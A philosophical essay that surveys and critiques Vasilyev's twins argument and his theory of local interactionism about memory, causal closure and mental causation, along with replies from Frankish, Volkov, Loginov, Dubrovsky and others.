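Keith Frankish's simple explanation is that memories reflect the past because the brain stores information about it. Disease and injury can destroy memories, and neuroscientists are learning how the brain stores them. If two brains miraculously reached the same state, we should expect their memories to match.

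He then imagines a memory device. A camera beside the eye takes snapshots and saves them on a drive in the skull. When the user says a date and time, a projector shows the matching picture on her retina. Two such devices could reach the same physical state by different routes, and the pictures in each tend to reflect its user's past. The premises of Vasilyev's argument are therefore true of the devices, yet two identical drives can't contain different pictures.

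Vasilyev agrees that the argument fails for purely physical systems. He says that it works for people as long as felt memories are not brain states, or at least we don't know that they are. The argument therefore depends more on his case against the identity theory than it seems to from the story of the two men. Even that case would not be enough, because an epiphenomenalist already believes that felt memories are distinct from brain states and can still believe that identical brains always produce identical memories.

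Daniel Dennett objects to the starting point, Vasilyev's description of experience as something we seem to access only from the first-person perspective. He doesn't discuss the premises. In his 1978 story *Where Am I?*, surgeons put Dennett's brain in a vat, from which it controls his body by radio, and a computer runs an exact duplicate of it. When someone switches control from one to the other, Dennett can't tell which is controlling his body. He takes this to show how little we know from the inside about what causes our thoughts.

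Vasilyev sees no parallel between the story and his physical twins, but he likes it and suggests a variation. If one eye and ear received signals from one body and the other eye and ear from another, a person could feel that she was in two places at once and even run into herself in the street. He admits that this might cast doubt on the idea that experiences are essentially private, and so lend some support to the identity theory, though not enough to change his mind.

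Volkov had published an objection similar to Frankish's in 2015, and he repeated it in the dissertation, which Vasilyev supervised. His example is a computer's hard disk, which could have reached its present state in different ways and whose file system records when each file was created and changed. Nobody would conclude from this that two physically identical disks could contain different records.

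Vasilyev's book had already tried to distinguish people from machines. In a passage that Volkov quotes, he writes that a robot without experience reacts to its surroundings according to its present state alone, regardless of how it reached that state. A human being's past, he says, is preserved in mental images rather than dissolving into "neutral neural codes". In the article, Vasilyev concludes that no purely mechanical system could simulate human behaviour exactly.

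Volkov doubts that memories are experiences while they are stored. Someone who knows three foreign languages remembers thousands of words, but remembering them all does not feel like anything. A memory of a summer's day may bring back the smell of cut grass, but only when the person recalls it. If the memory existed the rest of the time as an experience that nobody was having, it is hard to see how it could survive a night's sleep or a general anaesthetic.

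Evgeny Loginov (2019), reviewing a later book by Volkov, defends Vasilyev on this point. He says the premise concerns only the memories that a person is actually recalling, so it doesn't matter that stored vocabulary has no feel. This answers the example of the languages, but it creates another difficulty. If Anna isn't thinking of her grandmother's kitchen at noon but remembers it a minute later, the memory can't come from her brain alone, because Vera's brain is identical, or from an experience of the kitchen at noon, because she isn't having one. Vasilyev needs something else to preserve the difference between Anna and Vera.

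The book also gives an independent argument for step 4. Suppose local supervenience is true, and the brains of two doubles with different pasts gradually become identical. Vasilyev thinks the doubles would have to forget whatever distinguished their lives. With more doubles, each would have to forget more, until all were close to being zombies, even though they had no contact with one another. He considers this absurd.

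Volkov answers with the example of Dan, a businessman from Boston, and Phil, a jazz pianist from Beirut. As Dan's brain comes to match Phil's, Dan forgets his hours at the office but starts to "remember" playing "Caravan" and "Misty" in a small restaurant, so he doesn't end up with fewer memories. This answer is convincing, because Dan's new memories are false but don't bring him any closer to being a zombie.

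Volkov also suspects that the twins argument proves too much. If identical brains can have different pasts, perhaps identical worlds can too. People in two physically identical worlds could then have different memories, and the physical facts would not determine experience at all. To avoid this conclusion, Vasilyev argues that the more fully we describe an event, the fewer causes it could have had. For example, fewer things could make a ball bounce two metres than could make it bounce at all. A complete description would have to include the state of the whole world, and would leave only one possible cause.

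Volkov replies with the example of a billiard ball that could have reached its pocket off either the left or the right cushion. Filling the Sahara with such tables would increase the number of possible histories rather than reduce it. Loginov objects that adding tables is not the same as describing one table more fully, and that a complete description of a single ball would already include its relations to everything else.

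Loginov is right about the tables, but the example of the bouncing ball doesn't establish Vasilyev's claim either. The laws of nature, not the amount of detail in our description, determine whether the present state of the whole world could have had more than one past. Some laws, such as those of classical mechanics as physicists usually understand them, would allow only one. Vasilyev needs the actual laws to be like this, or some other reason why physically identical worlds must contain the same memories when physically identical brains need not.

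## Local interactionism: the proposed solution and its reception

If the twins argument succeeds, Anna and Vera take different drinks because of their memories, although their brains are identical. Causal closure then seems to be false, since nonphysical memories make the difference between the twins' movements. Epiphenomenalists avoid this difficulty, but Vasilyev faces it because he wants to keep both closure and the influence of experience. He calls this combination *local interactionism*. He thinks that physical causes are enough to explain what a person does when we consider the whole world, but that we must also mention her experiences when we consider only her brain.

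### Why keep causal closure?

Vasilyev is not very worried that physics would collapse without closure. He cites the British philosopher David Papineau, who showed that experimental physicists did without the principle until the twentieth century. He adds that the relation between quantum mechanics and closure is unclear, since on some interpretations a conscious observer plays a crucial role in what happens during a measurement.

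He takes another reason more seriously. David Hume pointed out that all our reasoning about facts relies on the belief that the future will resemble the past, and Vasilyev argues that this belief already includes closure. Suppose a physical event could occur without anything physical before it making it occur. If event A came before event B yesterday and A happens again today, we would have no reason to expect B, because whatever produced it yesterday might now be missing. Supposing that A contained a hidden mental cause wouldn't help, because we don't observe other people's experiences, and if identical brains can have different experiences, we can't work them out from the physical facts either. So anyone who expects the world to go on as before must believe in closure for everything outside her own body, including other people's behaviour. It is then reasonable for her to apply it to herself.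 Vasilyev says this argument needs more detail, and he assumes closure for the rest of the article.

The argument is doubtful even as an outline. As physicists usually understand radioactivity, nothing determines when a particular radium atom will decay, yet they can predict that about half of a radium sample will remain after 1,600 years. So we can rely on regularities without believing that every event has a sufficient cause. Dubrovsky also objects that closure does not fit modern physics, citing the Big Bang and the correlations between entangled particles.

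The argument may also support the wrong kind of closure, local rather than global. When I strike a match, I expect a flame whatever is happening in Australia. If trust in the future commits us to anything, it commits us to expecting similar results from similar local circumstances. But Vasilyev concludes that identical people offered the same drinks may behave differently because of physical facts elsewhere. Nobody has ever seen the state of the whole world repeat, so a principle that applied only to the whole world would not help us predict anything.

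In the 2009 book, Vasilyev starts from a stronger principle, "the identity of past and future", which he says holds strictly and in both directions. According to Beavitt, Vasilyev uses a similar principle in the 2014 book to explain why physically identical worlds must contain the same memories even though identical brains need not. Vasilyev claims we can't help believing that the present state of the world we experience allows only one past and one future. If the same physical world could contain different memories, it could also have a different past and a different future.

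This is the kind of reason he needed in reply to Volkov, but it is not clear that we have such a belief. We expect the same causes to have the same effects, but we don't expect the same effect always to have the same cause. A broken cup might have fallen or been thrown, and Vasilyev's own twins argument begins with a similar example. Most people probably have no conviction about how many pasts the whole world could have had.

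### Causes outside the brain

With closure in place, the rest of the theory follows in a few steps. Applied to Anna and Vera, they are:

1. Anna and Vera have identical brains but do different things.
2. Everything they do has a physical cause.
3. Their brains don't differ, so some physical difference outside their brains must help to explain why they act differently.
4. If Anna had the same brain but Vera's memories, the physical world would therefore differ from ours somewhere outside her brain.

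So local supervenience fails, but global supervenience can still hold, and laws can still connect experiences with the physical world. Vasilyev says that closure and local interactionism together confirm global supervenience. They support it but don't prove it, because closure requires a physical difference only where behaviour differs. Two physically identical worlds might contain slightly different experiences of red, if the difference never affected behaviour.

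Vasilyev does not identify the distant physical factors. In the 2021 discussion with colleagues, he admits that it is not immediately clear what they are, and suggests that for twins in the same world they have something to do with the twins' different locations. He gives a further hint in the 2014 book. We naturally think the past influences the present, but past events no longer exist, so something in the present must stand in for them. Memories can do this, and so can physical facts that mark the difference between our world and one in which events would develop differently. In Anna's case, one such fact might be an old juice stain on her grandmother's kitchen table.

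It is hard to see how this could work. At noon the twins have identical brains and see and hear the same things. A moment later some neuron must fire in Anna's brain but not in Vera's. If the stain is part of the cause, it must help to fire a neuron hundreds of kilometres away without any signal reaching it. Vasilyev acknowledges this difficulty and says that in general we have no empirical evidence for causes of this kind.

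In the book, Vasilyev turned to quantum mechanics. Dubrovsky quotes him as comparing the role of experience to that of whatever makes a quantum system settle into one definite state, and as suggesting that a "private space" for mental states arises wherever a material system shows quantum effects, possibly even in systems much more primitive than brains. Vasilyev admits that some hypotheses of this sort already look shaky but is confident that "something will certainly be found here". On the standard theory, entanglement would not explain why Anna is more likely than Vera to take the juice. It correlates the results of measurements on distant particles, but nothing that happens in one place changes the odds of a result in the other.

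### Experience as a condition

If physical causes are enough once we include the distant ones, Anna's memory seems to have no effect of its own. Vasilyev replies that the distant physical factor looks more like the one with no effect, since causes normally act nearby and he thinks he has already shown that memories make a difference when we consider the brain alone. If we still want to call the distant factor a real cause, we have to explain why it can act at a distance here when distant things usually can't. His explanation is that it can do so only where there is an experience of the right kind.

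Anna's memory is therefore like the oxygen around a match. Striking the match lights it, but only if there is oxygen. The memory is not a link in the causal chain from the kitchen to her hand. If it were, the next physical event would have a nonphysical immediate cause, and closure would be false. Vasilyev says that experiences have "causal relevance, if not causal efficacy".

He uses this to support his answer to the "why" question, that the brain needs experience to produce ordinary human behaviour. He adds that being able to take account of one's own history could be a big evolutionary advantage. In a note from the book that Dubrovsky quotes, Vasilyev also claims to have solved what Ned Block calls the "harder problem" of how we could tell whether a creature physically unlike us is conscious. His answer is that the creature could not behave as we do without consciousness.

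Vasilyev only outlines an answer to how the brain produces experience. If experiences are conditions for distant causes to operate, we should expect them in systems whose behaviour isn't fully determined by local physical causes. The mechanism that produces experience should therefore be related to this incomplete determination. This might help scientists decide where to look, but it doesn't explain why such systems should feel anything. A radium atom, for example, presumably feels nothing, although local causes don't determine when it will decay.

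Dubrovsky's main complaint is that Vasilyev never explains how something nonphysical can act on something physical. Vasilyev's answer in the 2014 book is that local interactionists don't have to explain this, because they think the real causes of behaviour are physical. But they still have to explain how a nonphysical memory *enables* a physical cause to act, which seems just as mysterious.

At the beginning of the article Vasilyev calls Chalmers's idea that experience underlies matter bizarre, but at the end he says that Chalmers's approach is "probably the most fruitful one after all". He keeps the claim that physical causes depend on experience but drops the claim that physical properties need experience as their basis. In Chalmers's version experience, or something like it, would have to exist wherever there is matter, whereas in Vasilyev's only the unusual causes that act on certain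 systems, such as brains, depend on it.

Vasilyev's version is less extravagant than Chalmers's in that it doesn't have to suppose that a stone contains anything like experience. But it needs causes that no physicist has found, which makes it more extravagant in another way. Chalmers can leave physics as it is because he only suggests what lies behind the properties that physicists describe. Vasilyev had complained that Chalmers's idea lacked arguments. The twins argument supports his own version, but if that argument fails, his version has little more support than Chalmers's.

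### Does experience still do any work?

An epiphenomenalist could accept everything Vasilyev says about distant causes. She would hold that Anna's brain and the distant physical facts together produce both the memory and the movement of the hand, and that the memory has no effects.

In the 2014 book, Vasilyev denies that his view amounts to this kind of global epiphenomenalism. He says that the distant causes could not have their effect without the experiences, but also that the physical causes are sufficient. These claims are consistent, because if global supervenience holds, the physical facts guarantee the experiences. But the epiphenomenalist can agree that Anna's hand would not have moved without the memory, on the grounds that the physical facts would then have been different too.

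We know that a match needs oxygen because we can remove the oxygen, strike the match in the same way and see that it doesn't light. We can't do the same with Anna's memory, because according to Vasilyev the laws of nature don't allow it to be removed while the physical world stays as it was. We therefore couldn't find out by observation whether the memory is a condition of the movement or only a by-product of the movement's causes.

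This is awkward for Vasilyev, who rejects the identity theory because nobody could verify it. He explains his standard more fully in the 2014 book than in the 2009 article. He thinks that general principles such as "every event has a cause" need only change what we expect to observe, but that a claim of identity should have direct observable consequences beyond a correlation. In his view, the identity theory has none.

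Part of local interactionism passes this test. If we could make physical twins with different pasts, we could offer them drinks and see what they took. Nobody can make such twins, but we know what we would be looking for. A more practical experiment might be to look for neurons whose activity depends on distant objects when no signal could reach them. Finding neurons whose firing isn't fully determined by known local causes would be much weaker evidence, because chance or an unknown local cause could also explain it.

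Vasilyev's claim that experiences are conditions and not by-products has no observable consequences that the epiphenomenalist's version lacks. He should therefore reject it by the standard he applies to the identity theory.

Vasilyev might reply that he is only describing the world as our natural beliefs present it. In the 2014 book he says that "we cannot know how things really are", but that if we follow these beliefs consistently we arrive at local interactionism. This claim is more modest and may not need the same kind of verification. But it would then describe what we are committed to believing about why we have experiences, which is not quite what Chalmers asked.

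Some evidence also counts against the theory. According to Dubrovsky, the 2009 book says the theory casts doubt on whether scientists can find fixed neural correlates of conscious states, especially mental images. He answers that researchers such as Gallant, Nishimoto and Nicolelis were already finding them by decoding brain activity. These results don't refute Vasilyev, because nobody has tested people with identical brains and different pasts. But the more scientists can learn about an image from the brain alone, the less reason there is to look for part of its basis outside the brain.

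### Machines and the can of cola

Vasilyev claims that no purely mechanical system could exactly reproduce human behaviour, which puts him at odds with Searle. Searle allowed that a program might imitate understanding perfectly without having any, but Vasilyev says that the Chinese Room could not even answer "What time is it now?" E. V. Smirnov (2012), in *Китайская комната, китайский робот и "системный ответ"* ("The Chinese Room, the Chinese Robot and the 'Systems Reply'"), discusses Vasilyev's 2007 essay on the Room and the can of Coca-Cola. In that essay, Vasilyev concludes that if anyone could program intelligent behaviour, the resulting system would have to be conscious. He has in mind a robot that can see and move as well as talk. The robot as a whole might understand Chinese, even though the man inside it still would not.

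Smirnov replies that the Room could say it doesn't know, as a person in a dark room without a clock would. He also quotes Volkov, who compares the question about the can to asking someone whether there is a can of cola between the two halves of her brain. Their objections seem right, and today's chatbots can get the time from a computer's clock. Even if the twins argument is sound, the broader claim about machines does not follow. The argument would show only that a machine with an exact copy of Anna's brain might not behave like Anna. An engineer could add a component that recorded Anna's past, and the machine's present physical state could then determine that it would choose the juice.

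### The Russian reception

In his critique of the 2009 book, Dubrovsky complains, among other things, that Vasilyev ignores Russian colleagues who work on the same problem, including A. Yu. Alekseev, S. F. Nagumanova and Nina Yulina, and mentions Dubrovsky's own theory only in a note. On that theory, an experience is information and a brain process is the code that carries it. A storm warning can have the same effect whether it is spoken or sent in Morse code, so Dubrovsky thinks that the information, not the physical properties of its carrier, explains the effect.

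Vasilyev asks in a note whether the experience can do anything that the neural code can't. If not, it is hard to see why we need experiences at all. Dubrovsky answers that explaining causation by information requires different principles from explaining physical causation. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since we can explain an event in two ways without its having two causes. But one could ask Vasilyev much the same question about his distant physical causes, which are supposed to be sufficient for everything we do.

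Vasilyev and Dubrovsky also disagree about free will. In the book, Vasilyev argues that our sense of being able to act in different ways is an illusion that comes from not knowing all the details of our situation. Dubrovsky thinks that without free will there could be no real mental causation, and that Vasilyev could not even claim to be the author of his own book. Vasilyev considers free will and mental causation separate questions, and in 2017 he published a defence of compatibilism, the view that free will is compatible with determinism. Loginov calls his position "ultracompatibilism" because Vasilyev treats desires as conditions for physical causes to operate. On this view, a person could act freely by acting on her desires, even if physical causes determine what she does.

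Most of the later discussion concerns Vasilyev's *Consciousness and Things* (2014). According to the Moscow Center's notice, this book divides the mind-body problem into seven connected questions and sets out in full the solutions sketched in the 2009 book. Hardproblem.ru's *Discussion on "Consciousness and Things", a book by V.Vasilyev* (2018) reports that philosophers at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow discussed it on 7 March 2014. Diana Gasparyan and Konstantin Pavlov-Pinus published articles on it in the journal *Vox* that year, and Fyodor Girenok wrote about it in *Date Palm Compote*. Loginov also lists Alexander Mishura's "Common Sense Strikes Back" (2014) among the responses to Vasilyev's argument.

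Beavitt's own review is sympathetic. He thinks the main point of Vasilyev's position is that it may be more useful than its rivals, not that it is truer. But he regrets that Vasilyev says so little about how one conscious person interacts with another. Beavitt also reports Alexey Safronov's view that Vasilyev set out to combine analytic philosophy with phenomenology, the study of experience as it appears to us, but ended up on the analytic side.

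In *Local interactionism the new solution to the problem of mental causation* (2016), Kuznetsov agrees with Jaegwon Kim that naturalists cannot solve the problem of mental causation in its traditional form, and considers Vasilyev's theory as a new solution. In an earlier piece, which Beavitt summarises, Kuznetsov argued that only conceptual objections could threaten the theory. He thought the hardest task was to define "local" and "non-local" without making the theory relative.

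This difficulty is serious. If we consider only Anna's brain, we have to mention her memory to explain why she takes the juice, but if we also consider her grandmother's kitchen, the physical facts may be enough. Whether her memory makes a difference then seems to depend on which physical facts we choose to include. The 2014 book defines mental states as local to the material system that generates them, which is meant to limit those facts to the ones about her brain. But according to Vasilyev, Anna's brain could have been in exactly the same state without this memory, so it is unclear why he thinks her brain alone generates it.
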